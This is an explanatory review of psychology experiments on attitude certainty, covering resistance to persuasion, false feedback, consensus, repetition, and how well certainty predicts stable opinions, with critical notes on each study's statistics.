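Tormala and Petty examined the lists of counterarguments and found no differences in their number, quality or focus in any of the experiments. The extra certainty of students who expected strong arguments therefore doesn't seem to have come from working harder and thinking of better replies, which would have warranted some of it.

Students who saw the "strong" label did, however, rate the message as more compelling and believe they had argued against it more successfully. In one experiment, this belief statistically accounted for the label's effect on certainty.

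Tormala and Petty also manipulated whether students believed they had resisted the attack. Certainty increased among students who believed they had resisted and did not change among those who believed they had given way. Students therefore became more certain only if they believed both that the attack was strong and that they had resisted it.

Tormala and Petty explain this with attribution theory, which concerns how people explain behaviour. If a colleague snaps at someone, an observer may conclude that the colleague is bad-tempered, but not if he has just been insulted, because the insult explains why he snapped. On this account, people explain their own resistance in the same way. A student who keeps her view after a strong attack concludes that the view must be right, since otherwise the arguments would have changed her mind. If the attack was weak, its weakness explains why she kept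 her view, so she infers nothing about whether the view is right.

This is close to correct reasoning with a likelihood ratio, and the students made mistakes mainly because the researchers had misinformed them. All of them had read the same message and written similar replies, so keeping their view was equally good evidence in both groups. Tormala and Petty elsewhere describe the message's arguments as moderate, a mixture of strong and weak ones. The "strong" group therefore probably gave themselves too much credit for resisting the arguments, and the "weak" group may have given themselves too little.

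The instruction to list counterarguments makes resistance even less informative. Someone who sets out to find faults in a proposal will usually find some, whether or not the proposal is good. A student who had tried equally hard to find merits in the exam and still opposed it would have had a better reason to feel more certain.

Tormala and Petty also suggest a slightly different explanation, that the label made students trust their own counterarguments more. A student may have thought that one exam could not sum up four years of work, and given that thought more weight once she believed it had defeated the university's strongest arguments. The two explanations are hard to separate because in both she overrates how well she argued, without gaining a new argument.

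### A second attack, and how inoculation differs

In another experiment, students argued against the first message and reported their attitudes, then spent about 15 minutes on an unrelated task. They then read a second message with new arguments for the exam. Students who had seen the "strong" label on the first message did not change their attitudes significantly. Those who had seen the "weak" label became more favourable to the exam, by about as much as the control group did.

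Tormala and Petty attribute this resistance to the students' greater certainty, but a simpler explanation is that students who believed they had already heard the university's strongest arguments may have assumed any new ones would be weaker. They could then have dismissed the second message without feeling any surer of their own views. A second message from somebody else with a different case to make would have separated these explanations better.

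Other evidence that certainty makes people harder to persuade has similar gaps. In a master's thesis, *Attitude-Relevant Thought, Attitude Certainty, and Resistance to Persuasion*, DeAngelis (2012) argued that the works researchers usually cite for this claim do not properly test it. Certainty also does not always have this effect. *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty* (2008) reports three experiments in which greater certainty strengthened one-sided attitudes but weakened mixed ones. If a student sees good points on both sides, her greater certainty may partly be certainty that she is torn.

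The idea that a failed attack can protect a belief predates these experiments. In the 1960s William McGuire developed inoculation, which prepares people to resist persuasion by exposing them to a weakened attack that they can refute. He named it after vaccination, in which a weakened germ prepares the body for a dangerous one. Vogel and Wanke report that inoculated people in his work resisted a later attack considerably better than unprepared people. People who had received only arguments supporting their belief did no better than the unprepared group.

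McGuire thought that inoculation worked by giving people the motivation and the means to defend a belief. An easily beaten attack shows them that the belief can be challenged, and refuting it gives them practice and some answers. eCampusOntario's open textbook chapter *ELM and Resisting Persuasion* describes the same process in someone who anticipates the arguments she may hear and prepares a reply to each. It adds that such efforts can backfire if people feel that someone with power over them is trying to make up their minds for them.

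Tormala and Petty's procedure and McGuire's inoculation both use an attack that fails, but the two theories make different predictions about weak attacks. McGuire expected a weak attack to protect people. In the second-message experiment, the attack that students believed to be weak gave them no protection. This doesn't refute McGuire, because he mostly studied truisms that people had never had to defend, whereas students can probably think of objections to an extra exam without training.

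Inoculation can also justify extra confidence, which a label cannot do. Someone who learns why a graph is misleading can explain the problem when she sees a similar one. But a trainer who presents only a weak version of the opposing case may leave people confident that they can answer objections they have never heard.

Researchers can check whether people with such training still change their minds when they hear a good argument. Brad Sagarin and Robert Cialdini trained people to resist persuasion from illegitimate sources, such as people posing as experts. According to Knowles and Linn, the training also made legitimate sources more persuasive to participants. This suggests that participants had learned to tell the sources apart, rather than simply becoming more stubborn. Tormala and Petty's second-message experiment had no comparable check, such as a group that received much better arguments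 the second time.

### When resisting leaves people no surer

In two further experiments by Tormala and Petty, students who argued against a message became more certain only if it came from an expert. This fits their account, because resisting someone who knows little about the subject is a small achievement. The effect also appeared when nobody told the students to argue back, which suggests it does not depend on the instruction used in the earlier studies.

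The increase in certainty seems to depend on careful thought. In one study, certainty increased mainly among participants who reported thinking hard about the message, and in another, mainly among people who generally enjoy thinking. Skimming an article and dismissing it probably won't make someone more certain of their view.

The role of thinking in resistance is not settled. In a thesis at Queen's University in Canada, Lindenberger tried to separate how much people think about a message from how much they believe they have thought about it, and found no clear evidence that either has its own effect on resistance. Believing that one had thought more had marginal effects opposite to those predicted, although Lindenberger suggests that the manipulations may have been too weak.

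#### Resisting badly

Certainty can also fall after an attack that changes nobody's attitude. Tormala and Petty had students rate their certainty, read the message about the exam and type their counterarguments into a computer. The computer then appeared to compare these with earlier participants' counterarguments. It randomly told some students that theirs were strong and others that theirs were weak.

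Attitudes stayed the same in both groups. Students who believed their counterarguments were weak became less certain, while the others remained about as certain as before. Perhaps the others didn't become surer because they started at about 7 on a nine-point scale, which left little room for a rise, and because the researchers hadn't told them that the message was strong.

Tormala and Petty then asked the students how many phone calls they would be willing to make to tell other undergraduates about the benefits of the exam. Attitudes correlated with willingness at .42 among students who believed they had argued well and at .16 among those who believed they had argued badly. But the reported significance level for the .16 correlation implies a group of only about 28 students, and if both groups were that small, a gap of this size could easily arise by chance.

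Across four experiments, Tormala and Petty found that people who thought they had resisted poorly lost certainty, relied less on their attitudes when deciding how to act, and were easier to persuade afterwards. So an attack that seems to have failed may still make the next one more likely to succeed. The loss of certainty was as unwarranted as the earlier gains, because the computer's verdict did not depend on what the students had written.

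#### Trying to resist and failing

Derek Rucker and Petty (2004) studied people who tried to argue against an extremely compelling message and ended up agreeing with it. These people were surer of their new view than others who had changed their minds by the same amount without trying to resist. Rucker and Petty proposed that a person who looks for flaws and finds none concludes that the other side must have a very good case.

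This inference can be sound. A structural engineer who tries hard to find a fault in a bridge design and fails has some evidence that the design is safe. But someone with no engineering training would probably find no fault even in a dangerous design, and might still be impressed by it.

In a later review of this work, Petty, Tormala and Rucker write that people who try to resist persuasion and fail are sometimes more confident in their new attitude, and sometimes less, than people who never tried to argue back.

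### Refuting the attack or supporting one's own view

People can respond to an attack by counterarguing (refuting what the other side has said) or by bolstering (adding support to their own view). For example, a student is counterarguing if she replies that graduates' salaries might have risen without the exam, and bolstering if she replies that the exam would ruin her last term.

Experiments have produced conflicting results about whether bolstering or counterarguing works better. In *An Experimental Examination of Strategies for Resisting Persuasion* (Cameron, Jacks and O'Brien, 2002), participants listened to a persuasive message and then copied out statements that fitted one of five strategies. Copying bolstering statements helped people resist, but copying counterarguments did not. Jacks and Cameron (2003) studied the responses people came up with themselves and found that counterarguing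 was the most effective. The results may differ because a person who copies someone else's reply has no reason to think she has defeated the argument.

In *Resistance strategies and attitude certainty in persuasion*, Blankenship and colleagues (2023) expected the strength of an attack to affect people's certainty if they think they have refuted it, but not if they think they have only supported their own side. They tested this without asking anyone to respond in a particular way.

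The first experiment used 241 students who favoured drug testing for people on welfare. They all read the same three arguments against it, but some were told beforehand that these were the strongest available and others that they were the weakest. They then wrote down up to four thoughts. After a fake computer analysis of these thoughts, every student received a score of 9 out of 10. Some were told that the score was for refuting the message, and others that it was for supporting their original opinion.

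Among students who believed they had refuted the message, certainty averaged 7.0 with the "strong" label and 6.12 with the "weak" label, a difference of 0.53 standard deviations. Among those who believed they had supported their own view, the averages, 6.53 and 6.66, did not differ significantly. So the label affected certainty only among students who thought they had refuted the message.

A second experiment with 287 students, on a plan to have students work for their university, produced the same pattern. Students who believed they had refuted a strong message averaged 6.93, and the published average for those who believed they had refuted a weak one is 6.38. That difference would be only about 0.34 standard deviations, but Blankenship and colleagues report 0.53. The 6.38 is probably an error, since they give the same average for all the students who saw the "weak" label. An average of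 about 6.14 would fit the other published figures and make the difference roughly half a standard deviation.

In this second experiment, students who believed they had refuted a strong message also thought they knew more about the plan. They rated their knowledge at 5.6 out of 9, compared with 4.64 for those who believed they had refuted a weak message, even though everyone had read the same text. The first group was also more willing to discuss their opinion in public, argue with an opponent and sign a petition.

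Neither experiment had a control group, so it is unclear whether the "strong" label raised certainty or the "weak" label lowered it. Blankenship and colleagues describe the result as a loss of certainty after a weak attack. Attention may also have affected certainty, because students in the first experiment who saw the "strong" label reported engaging more with the message. However, this was equally true of those who believed they had only supported their own view, and their certainty did not rise.

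The false feedback matters for people who want to avoid becoming overconfident. A student who believes she has supported her own view may be harder to mislead about how strong the attack was. But she may also ignore its actual strength and fail to notice when she hasn't answered a good argument.

### Telling people what their view rests on

False feedback can raise people's certainty even when it isn't about how well they argued. In *Values and attitude certainty* (2022), Blankenship and colleagues told people that their thoughts came from their deepest values. They measured the two parts of certainty, clarity and correctness, separately.

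In the first of three studies, 190 students read an editorial calling for an end to civil rights policies and wrote down their thoughts. A computer told one group that important values formed a strong basis for those thoughts (9 out of 10) and another group that they formed a weak basis (2 out of 10). A third group received no feedback. Attitude clarity averaged 6.36 in the "strong basis" group, 5.57 in the "weak basis" group and 5.59 in the group without feedback. Attitudes towards civil rights policies did not differ between the groups.

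All 97 students in the second study heard that values lay behind their thoughts. Some heard that these values were equality, social justice and broadmindedness, and others that they were ambition, power and wealth. Students who cared much more about the first set reported clearer views when told that their thoughts came from it. Among students with a weaker preference for those values, the feedback made no significant difference to clarity. People seem to need to find the explanation plausible or flattering before it makes them feel surer.

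The third study used the original feedback again, with 150 students. Those in the "strong basis" group again reported greater clarity, by about half a standard deviation. They also believed they had resisted the editorial more successfully and were more willing to act on their view. They had seen the feedback only after writing their thoughts, so it could not have improved their arguments.

The "strong basis" feedback, which linked people's attitudes to their values, probably made them feel somewhat more correct, though by only about half as much as it raised clarity. Correctness was higher in the "strong basis" group in both studies that used this feedback, by about a quarter of a standard deviation each time. Neither difference was significant alone, but a simple combination of the two results would be (p ≈ .03). Blankenship and colleagues conclude instead that a link with values raises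 clarity but not correctness, which would make the effect fairly harmless.

Luttrell and colleagues (2016) used similar false feedback to persuade people that their views had a moral basis. Views that people came to see as moral were harder for a later message to change, although the researchers had given no moral argument for them. A real connection to one's values can be a good reason to care about an issue, but it doesn't show that the factual claims behind a view are true. For example, a person can oppose a vaccine out of concern for children and still be mistaken about what it does.

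### The replication record

Tormala and Petty repeated their main result several times, but few independent groups seem to have tried. There appears to be no published, preregistered direct replication of the 2002 experiments. Preregistered studies commit to a method and analysis before data are collected, because researchers who can choose among many analyses afterwards are more likely to find an effect that isn't there.

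The closest later tests are the two 2023 experiments by Blankenship and colleagues, who kept the "strong" and "weak" labels but used new topics and a different procedure. They shared their data and had more than 50 students in every group. In both experiments, the label mattered more to people who thought they had refuted the message, though this key result was only modestly significant (p = .02 and .03). The label's effect was still close to that in Tormala and Petty's second study, at around half a standard deviation.

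Mixed results in replicating related findings are a reason to want a direct replication. *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* (2017) describes how Many Labs 3, a project in which many laboratories repeated the same experiments, failed to reproduce a classic persuasion result by Petty and colleagues. Luttrell, Petty and Xu then identified possible weaknesses in the project's procedure and obtained the original result with a revised one. This suggests that such effects can be real but depend on details of the procedure, in which case they may also be less common outside the laboratory.

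The experiments cover a narrow range of people and situations. Tormala and Petty's main studies used undergraduates and a single topic, the compulsory exam. Blankenship and colleagues added drug testing, university service and civil rights policies, but also used American students. Most of the experiments measured certainty within minutes of the feedback, and even the second attack came only about 15 minutes after the first. Some participants may also have guessed what the researchers expected. A student who has just been told she refuted the strongest arguments available might feel silly saying she is unsure.

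The experiments also don't show whether the extra certainty would last once participants learned that the feedback behind it was false. Blankenship and colleagues told them this only at the end, after measuring their certainty for the last time.

In *Meta-Cognition and Resistance to Political Persuasion*, Vitriol, Lavine and Borgida describe their study as the first test of these ideas outside the laboratory. They followed 295 students through the 2012 American presidential campaign, asking in September whom they supported and how confident they were. In the weeks before the election, each student read a message attacking either Barack Obama or Mitt Romney, wrote down their thoughts and rated their confidence again.

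In an experiment by Vitriol and colleagues, students who knew and cared little about politics became less certain after an attack on their own candidate. Politically engaged students wrote more counterarguments and stayed about as certain as before. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to reach significance in the predicted direction. The 95% confidence interval for the key difference between engaged and unengaged students narrowly included zero (−0.03 to 0.42). The engaged students may also have differed from the others in many ways besides how well they argued.

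The engaged students kept their certainty whether the message attacked their own candidate or the opponent, but they didn't become surer. Tormala and Petty's account might predict a rise after students fended off an attack, though Vitriol and colleagues thought this unlikely because these students already held strong opinions. The study therefore offers some support for the idea that people lose certainty when they can't answer an attack, but little for the idea that answering one makes them surer.

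## Laboratory experiments on consensus and repetition

People can also become surer of an opinion that nobody has attacked just by hearing that others share it or by stating it again.

### Two cues and two kinds of certainty

Petrocelli, Tormala and Rucker (2007), in *Unpacking attitude certainty*, ran four experiments on the difference between feeling clear about an opinion and feeling that it is correct. In the first, they used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups questions whose answers tend to rise and fall together. Questions about whether people knew their own view and questions about whether they thought it was right formed two separate groups.

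Prislin, Shaffer and Crowder (2012), in *Populism vs. Elitism*, later asked 130 students in San Diego similar questions. A statistical model with two kinds of certainty fitted the answers much better than a model with one. The two-part model scored 0.96 and the one-part model 0.79 on an index where 0.90 is the usual minimum, although the two-part model narrowly missed the threshold on another index.

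The second and third experiments by Petrocelli and colleagues tested what produces each kind of certainty. In the second, people who stated an attitude repeatedly became clearer about it but no surer that it was correct. In the third, undergraduates gave their opinion of a new university policy. Regardless of their answers, the experimenters told some that most other students in a survey shared their view and told others that very few did. Those who heard that most students agreed were surer of their opinion, and in particular surer that it was correct.

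The experimenters had invented the survey result, so the extra confidence had no basis. Part of the gap may have come from students who lost confidence when they heard that almost no one shared their view.

The fourth experiment tested how each kind of certainty affects resistance to counterarguments. People were harder to persuade the clearer they felt about their view and the more correct they felt it was, and each effect was independent of the other. So a person who has merely repeated her view may resist a good argument she would otherwise have accepted, even though she doesn't think her view is any more likely to be right than before.

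### Agreement, status and who is agreeing

Agreement matters less when people have another sign that they are right. Prislin and colleagues put each participant in a group with five confederates, who posed as participants but worked for the experimenters. Everyone took turns giving their opinions on legalising marijuana and their reasons, and the real participant always spoke first. Three confederates agreed with the participant in some groups and one did in others, while the rest disagreed.

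The experimenter then announced that one side's way of thinking was typical of future leaders and that its members could stay and talk to a senior researcher, while the other side could go. This gave half the participants high status and half low status, whether or not most of the group agreed with them. Their average ratings of how correct they felt, on a five-point scale, were as follows.

| | Most of the group disagreed | Most of the group agreed |
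|---|---|---|
| Low status | 2.81 | 3.44 |
| High status | 3.53 | 3.63 |

Agreement raised correctness by 0.80 standard deviations among participants with low status, but had no significant effect among those with high status. Prislin and colleagues conclude that status and agreement can substitute for each other.

The evidence for full substitution is fairly weak. The difference between the two effects of agreement only just reached significance. Among high-status participants, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of agreement was −0.34 to 0.62 standard deviations, so a moderate effect remains possible. The published effect of status among participants in the majority, 0.55, seems to be a misprint for 0.25, which fits the averages and the reported interval.

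The three higher averages in the table are close together, so the main effect may have been that people lost confidence when both the group and the experimenter rejected them. Prislin and colleagues did not measure certainty before the discussion, and every participant received some signal about both agreement and status. It is therefore unclear whether support made people surer or the lack of it made them less sure.

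The procedure also gave participants arguments, not just a head count. Those in the majority heard three people argue for their side and two against, while those in the minority heard one for and four against. Some of the difference in correctness may have come from these arguments, and that part of the difference could be warranted. When the experimenter favoured a majority, the announcement also described the majority's thinking as "normative and valid", which is close to telling participants that they were right.

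Status also raised clarity slightly, from 4.03 to 4.32, but agreement had no significant effect on it. Prislin and colleagues suggest that people pay closer attention to a view that could help them get ahead. But participants answered the questions soon after the announcement, so those with high status may just have been in a better mood when they rated their opinions.

It also matters who agrees. Tormala and Rucker describe research by Priester and Petty (2001), who found that people can feel torn about something when someone they like disagrees with them, or when someone they dislike agrees. A student might be less comfortable opposing the exam if she learned that the classmate she trusts least opposes it too. Tormala and Rucker also cite *Malleable Influence of Social Consensus on Attitude Certainty* (Clarkson, Tormala and colleagues, 2014), which reports an exception to the usual effect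 of consensus.

The quality of the arguments also matters. Tormala and DeSensi (2009) found that people were surer of their attitudes when a majority gave strong arguments than when it gave weak ones. When a minority gave the arguments, weak ones left people surer. Tormala and Rucker suggest that people trust their information more when the number of supporters and the quality of the arguments are consistent with each other.

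Visser and Mirabile (2004), whose work Prislin and colleagues review, placed participants in social networks whose members either all supported their attitudes or held a range of views. Participants in the supportive networks became more certain of their attitudes, which made them harder to persuade.

People seem to look for support for their views when they are unsure. Tormala and Rucker cite evidence that uncertainty can make people more attracted to others who share their views. In experiments by Sawicki and colleagues (2011), uncertain people chose more reading that supported their side than certain people did when the material was unfamiliar.

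### How people who feel correct treat opponents

Feeling correct also affects how people handle disagreement. Psychologists tested this by telling 258 students that they would debate a junk food tax online with someone who held the opposite view. Each student chose four opening messages from a list of nine. Some messages were combative, such as one declaring that the student planned to win, while others proposed looking for common ground or asked about the opponent's reasons.

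Students who felt more correct chose more combative messages, but students who felt clearer did not. Those who felt more correct also asked fewer questions about the opponent's reasons, though this was partly because they could send only four messages in all. Clarity and correctness were still fairly closely correlated, at .64.

The same researchers used an invented poll to test whether agreement causes this behaviour. They asked 115 Americans whether airlines should make clinically obese passengers pay for two seats. Participants who read that 86% of Americans shared their view sent more combative messages than those who read that only 14% did. But such messages were rare, averaging about half a message per person out of a possible four.

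In a further experiment with 110 people, those who read that most Americans agreed with them said they would push harder for their own view in a disagreement. They averaged 4.90 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.44 for those who read that most Americans disagreed. This time the invented poll raised clarity as well as correctness, but only correctness went with a more combative style. This could make the effect of a false poll harder to undo, since someone trying to win an argument may pay less attention to a good reason for changing her mind.

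### One person who sounds like many

Participants in these experiments learned directly how many people agreed with them. In everyday life, people often have to estimate this, and they rely partly on how familiar an opinion seems. In *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*, Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007) showed that one person can make an opinion seem widespread by repeating it.

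In their first experiment, 177 students read comments from a supposed discussion among five homeowners in New Jersey about preserving open space. Some read one comment in favour. Others read three similar comments, either all from one homeowner or each from a different one. The students then estimated what percentage of the state's homeowners supported the idea.

| What students read | Estimated support among homeowners |
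|---|---|
| One comment from one person | 57% |
| Three comments from one person | 66% |
| One comment from each of three people | 72% |

Two extra people raised the estimate by 15 percentage points, and two extra comments from Jim raised it by 9, about 60% as much. On the experiment's two rating scales, repetition had about 40% and 50% as much effect as extra people.

Weaver and colleagues report that, across their studies, one person speaking three times was on average 90% as influential as three people speaking once. This figure overstates the effect of repetition because it compares the final ratings rather than the increases. By the same method, a single comment in the New Jersey experiment would be 79% as influential as comments from three people.

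Most students knew that Jim was one person, and the results were similar when Weaver and colleagues looked only at the 137 who correctly remembered how many people had spoken. In a smaller experiment, 60 students imagined advising the music company Napster on whether to hire a chief executive from outside. They were equally likely to recommend an outsider after three comments from one employee as after one comment from each of three employees, and less likely after a single comment. Each group had only about 20 students, so this doesn't show that the two kinds of repetition have equally strong effects.

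#### Exact copies

In making their estimates, the students may have reasoned that Jim would not have kept repeating himself unless he sensed that the group agreed. But he might equally have repeated himself because nobody was convinced, so it is hard to know what a sensible listener should conclude.

Weaver and colleagues removed this ambiguity with an email from a member of an invented Belgian political party. All 305 participants read his argument for a more moderate policy on reproductive rights. Some also saw two identical copies further down the page, as if the email software had duplicated the message. Those who saw the copies estimated that 44% of party members shared his view, while those who saw the email once estimated 38%.

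An exact copy of an email adds no evidence about what other people think, yet the result held among the 271 participants who correctly reported that there was one author and whether the statements were identical. People can therefore know that several reports have a single source and still give them more weight than a single report. The effect was fairly small, at 0.28 standard deviations.

To test whether familiarity was responsible, Weaver and colleagues measured how quickly 196 students recognised words on a screen. Students who had read three comments from Jim recognised words related to open space, such as "tree" and "sports", 64 milliseconds faster than neutral words, compared with 22 milliseconds faster for students who had read one comment. Repetition had evidently made the topic easier to bring to mind.

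Students who recognised these words faster also tended to give higher estimates of support. But accounting for their speed reduced the effect of repetition on the estimates only from .17 to .14, so familiarity, at least as measured by this test, explained less than a fifth of the effect.

#### When people correct for repetition

People can discount repetition if they already know what a group thinks. In another experiment by Weaver and colleagues, 110 Harvard students read comments calling for a more moderate policy on abortion. Some believed the writer belonged to the Republican Party, whose position they probably knew, and others believed he belonged to the invented Belgian party. Repetition raised estimates of support in the Belgian party from 43% to 63%, but did not significantly change estimates for the Republicans.

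This correction may not last. Princeton students generally opposed adding professional schools, such as law or business schools, to their university. Weaver and colleagues showed students comments in favour of the idea, then immediately asked some of them how much support it had on campus. In this group, three comments from one student had no more effect than a single comment. Other students first spent about five minutes reading an unrelated article. Their estimates of support averaged 4.37 out of 7 after three comments from one student and 3.55 after a single comment.

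A similar delay affects whether people mistake a familiar name for a famous one. In an experiment by Jacoby and colleagues (1989), described by Weaver and colleagues, participants read invented names such as Sebastian Weisdorf. Immediately afterwards, they knew why the names seemed familiar and did not mistake them for famous ones. A day later, they were more likely to make that mistake, because they still found the names familiar but no longer remembered why.

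People also lose track of sources when they have too much to remember. Rothbart and colleagues (1978) showed participants statements that paired a name with a trait, such as "John is creative", and repeated some of them. Participants who saw 16 pairings kept the individuals apart fairly well. Those who saw 64 tended to treat repeated information about one person as if it described more members of the group. Someone who reads many posts about a policy could make the same mistake even if none of the posts were false.

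#### From apparent popularity to certainty

Weaver and colleagues measured how popular people thought an opinion was, but not how certain they were of their own. Perceived popularity could plausibly raise certainty, because Petrocelli and colleagues found that people feel more correct when they believe that others agree. But the effect of a few repetitions could be small. In the study by Prislin and colleagues, going from two to four people out of six on the participant's side raised how correct participants felt by an average of 0.34 points on a five-point scale. If the effect is proportional, the nine percentage points that Jim gained by repeating himself would raise it by about 0.1 points.

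Repetition also doesn't always persuade people. In an experiment by Harkins and Petty (1981), students read arguments for comprehensive exams at their university. Three arguments from one student persuaded them no more than one did. Weaver and colleagues suggest that these students already suspected their peers opposed the exams and so could discount the repetition. However, certainty may change even when attitudes don't, particularly among people who already agreed with the message.

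AI systems can produce the same kind of repetition. If a student puts her objections to three chatbots that run on the same model and all three agree, their agreement may be little more evidence than a single answer. The copied-email experiment suggests that she could give their answers too much weight even if she knew they shared a model. Networks of AI accounts posing as members of the public could create the same impression of agreement without her knowing.

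### Hearing a claim again

Repetition can also make factual claims seem more likely to be true. In experiments by Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), which Weaver and colleagues review, people judged statements they had read before to be more valid. Skurnik and colleagues (2005) found a similar effect.

The usual explanation is that people process a statement more easily the second time and take this ease as a sign that they have met it before. A familiar claim seems more trustworthy, perhaps because people think others are likely to believe it. Other ways of making a statement easier to process have a similar effect. People were more likely to accept a statement if it rhymed (McGlone and Tofighbakhsh, 2000) or was printed in a colour that was easy to read (Reber and Schwarz, 1999).

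Relying on familiarity is often reasonable. If a student keeps hearing that a local restaurant is good, she has probably heard it from several people who have eaten there. But if she has seen the same advertisement five times, the claim can feel just as familiar even though the repetition added no evidence. Weaver and colleagues argue that the feeling of familiarity depends little on whether a claim was repeated by several sources or by one.

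Repeating a factual claim may also make people more certain of opinions that depend on it. A student who reads several times that a single exam is a poor measure of four years' work may become surer of that claim, and therefore surer that her university should not introduce the exam. The experiments on truth support only the first step, the increased belief in the claim, because participants judged individual statements and not how certain they were of an opinion based on them.

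### Saying a view again

Stating an opinion, unlike hearing one, requires the speaker to bring her own view to mind. Holland and colleagues (2003), whose work Tormala and Rucker describe, had participants report their attitudes to two issues either once or six times, using a different scale each time. For participants who reported six times, the attitudes came to mind more easily and were held with more certainty. Petrocelli and colleagues' second experiment suggests that most of this extra certainty is clarity.

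Repetition may sometimes help people discover what they think, but it can also make an answer easier to recall without making it better thought out. Downing, Judd and Brauer (1992), in *Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Extremity*, found signs of this among 150 students who answered questions about 15 issues, including abortion rights, nuclear power and offshore oil drilling.

On average, 94% of a student's answers on an issue were on the same side, so most of these students already knew whether they were for or against. But the first time a computer asked whether an issue was good or bad, they answered about 0.13 seconds faster on issues they had already rated six times than on issues they had not rated. When the computer asked about the same issues again, the number of earlier ratings no longer made a reliable difference to their speed. If people take such quick answers as a sign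 that they know their own attitudes, some of the extra clarity may come from practice alone.

#### When repetition changes the opinion

Downing and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether repetition makes opinions more extreme. Their students answered questions about some of the issues one, three or five times. Half circled a number on a nine-point scale, and the other half chose between two words, such as "good" and "bad". Everyone then rated the issues on a 29-point scale from "oppose" to "support".

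Among students who had chosen between words, final ratings were more extreme on issues they had answered more often. Students who had used the nine-point scale showed no such pattern. Downing and colleagues think these students remembered roughly what number they had given and stayed close to it, although they had no direct evidence for this. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant (p = .08).

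Choosing between two words might have created the effect by forcing neutral students to take a side. Downing and colleagues therefore ran a second study in which they asked 61 students to say aloud how they felt about each issue, in their own words, and told them they could be neutral. The students then rated the issues on the 29-point scale, whose endpoints are 14 points from the middle.

| Times the student had spoken about the issue | Average distance from neutral |
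|---|---|
| 0 | 7.98 |
| 1 | 7.78 |
| 3 | 8.20 |
| 5 | 9.08 |

The trend was significant, though most of the increase came after the third statement. Speaking about an issue once made little difference. Two judges also rated the students' spoken answers. With repetition, the answers became slightly more extreme and contained less explanation, although both trends fell just short of significance (p = .06 and .08).

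It is not clear why this happens. People may take the ease with which an opinion comes to mind as a sign that they feel strongly about it. If so, differences in speed should explain the effect of repetition on extremity, but differences in extremity should not explain its effect on speed. In Downing and colleagues' analyses, the effect of repetition on each measure became non-significant after they controlled for the other, which only partly supports this explanation. They also suggest that people learn a stronger response to an issue by practising it.

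Repeating an opinion may have an effect even when people don't say it aloud. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) compare these results with experiments by Tesser and colleagues, in which people who thought about something for longer came to evaluate it more extremely. Downing and colleagues suggest that people who think about an issue may silently repeat their opinion of it, but acknowledge having no direct evidence of this.

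These findings suggest that repetition may change the attitude as well as its certainty, in which case an ordinary survey could detect the change. But if the survey uses a numbered scale every time, people may remember and repeat their earlier number, which would hide the change. This is most likely when the questions come close together, as they did in these experiments. A stability retest weeks later would depend less on such memories.

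#### The effect of a listener

Approval can also make an expressed opinion more extreme. In an experiment by Insko (1965), which Tormala and Rucker describe, research assistants telephoned undergraduates and asked whether they agreed with statements about a proposed springtime activity at their university. The assistants said "good" after some students' answers. Those students ended up with more extreme attitudes, although the assistants had given them no argument for or against the activity.

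A listener may help people understand their views without approving of those views. *The Listener Sets the Tone* (2018) links attentive, empathic and non-judgmental listening to greater clarity among speakers about the attitudes they share. It proposes that this happens because speakers feel less anxious and look more deeply into what they know. If that is right, some of the extra clarity is warranted, because speakers have examined their views as well as repeated them. The paper predicted that good listening, unlike agreement, would not make speakers feel more correct.

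### Finding reasons easily

People also become surer when they can easily think of arguments for their view. Haddock and colleagues (1999), whose experiment Tormala and Rucker describe, had participants write arguments for their own position on doctor-assisted suicide. Some had to write three, which is fairly easy, and others seven, which is hard. Among people whose attitudes were initially moderate, those who wrote three were more certain than those who wrote seven.

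People who wrote seven arguments for their view were no surer of it than those who wrote three, so their certainty did not depend only on the number of arguments. Tormala and Rucker explain that people treat arguments that come easily as more valid. Those who stop at three don't find out how soon they would have run out, but those who struggle to reach seven may conclude that their case is weak.

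Difficulty thinking of arguments can be useful evidence. A student who can't think of a single good reason to oppose the exam should probably be less sure that it is a bad idea. But in this experiment, the difficulty depended on how many arguments the researchers asked for, and people on the other side would probably have struggled to find seven too. She could make a fairer check by looking for the same number of arguments on each side and comparing their quality as well as how easily they came to mind.

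Haddock and colleagues' comparison also doesn't show whether the easy task raised certainty or the hard one lowered it. Either way, the result concerns the experience of finding arguments, which is different from repeatedly hearing a claim or stating an opinion. A person can repeat a slogan many times without being able to give one argument for it.

Access to outside information can also lead people to mistake ease for knowledge. Tormala and Rucker cite Fisher and colleagues (2015) for evidence that people feel more knowledgeable when they have internet access, even after researchers control for their actual knowledge. A student with a chatbot open might similarly mistake the arguments it readily supplies for her own understanding of the exam. Asking her to explain the arguments with the chatbot closed would give her a better idea of how much she had learned.

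## Surveys and follow-up studies on whether certainty keeps a view stable

People who are very sure of an opinion often give the same answer when asked again weeks later. Their certainty may keep the opinion in place, or something else, such as years of bad flights with one airline, may make them both certain and consistent. The extra certainty from a false poll would help an opinion last only if certainty itself keeps opinions in place.

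### Surer people and their later answers

In a 2012 thesis reviewing the research, DeAngelis counted only one study of whether surer people keep their attitudes for longer. In that study, *Meta-Judgmental Versus Operative Indexes of Psychological Attributes* (1996), the psychologist John Bassili surveyed people by telephone, challenged their answers, and asked again about two weeks later. The surer respondents changed their answers less when challenged, and their answers were more consistent between the two surveys.

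Bassili also compared two kinds of measures of attitude strength. Self-reports ask people about their own attitude, for example how certain they are of it. Operative measures, as Bassili called them, record how people answer, such as how long they take. The operative measures were generally better at predicting whose answers would change. Certainty did well for a self-report, though, and Koriat and Adiv (2011), in *The Construction of Attitudinal Judgments*, count it with response speed among the best predictors of whether attitudes last.

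Self-reports and operative measures can give different results even when they seem to measure the same thing. Holbrook and Krosnick (2010), in *Operative and meta-psychological manifestations of attitude accessibility*, distinguish how readily an attitude comes to mind from how readily people think it does. An invented poll might therefore change how sure people say they are without changing how they arrive at their answers.

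Eaton, Majka and Visser (2008), in *Emerging perspectives on the structure and function of attitude strength*, describe research on people's policy views before an election. People who were certain of their views and people who considered them important were both more likely to say they would vote, but only importance predicted whether they voted.

Conner, Wilding and Norman (2022) compared certainty with seven other predictors of attitude stability in a larger study, *Testing predictors of attitude strength as determinants of attitude stability*. They surveyed 477 British adults twice, a month apart, about six ways of avoiding COVID-19, such as wearing a face covering. Each extra point of certainty on a seven-point scale multiplied the odds of having a steadier than typical attitude by 2.25. When the analysis also included the other predictors, such as importance and how much people thought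 they knew, the figure fell to 1.23. Importance was then the strongest predictor, at 1.43 per point.

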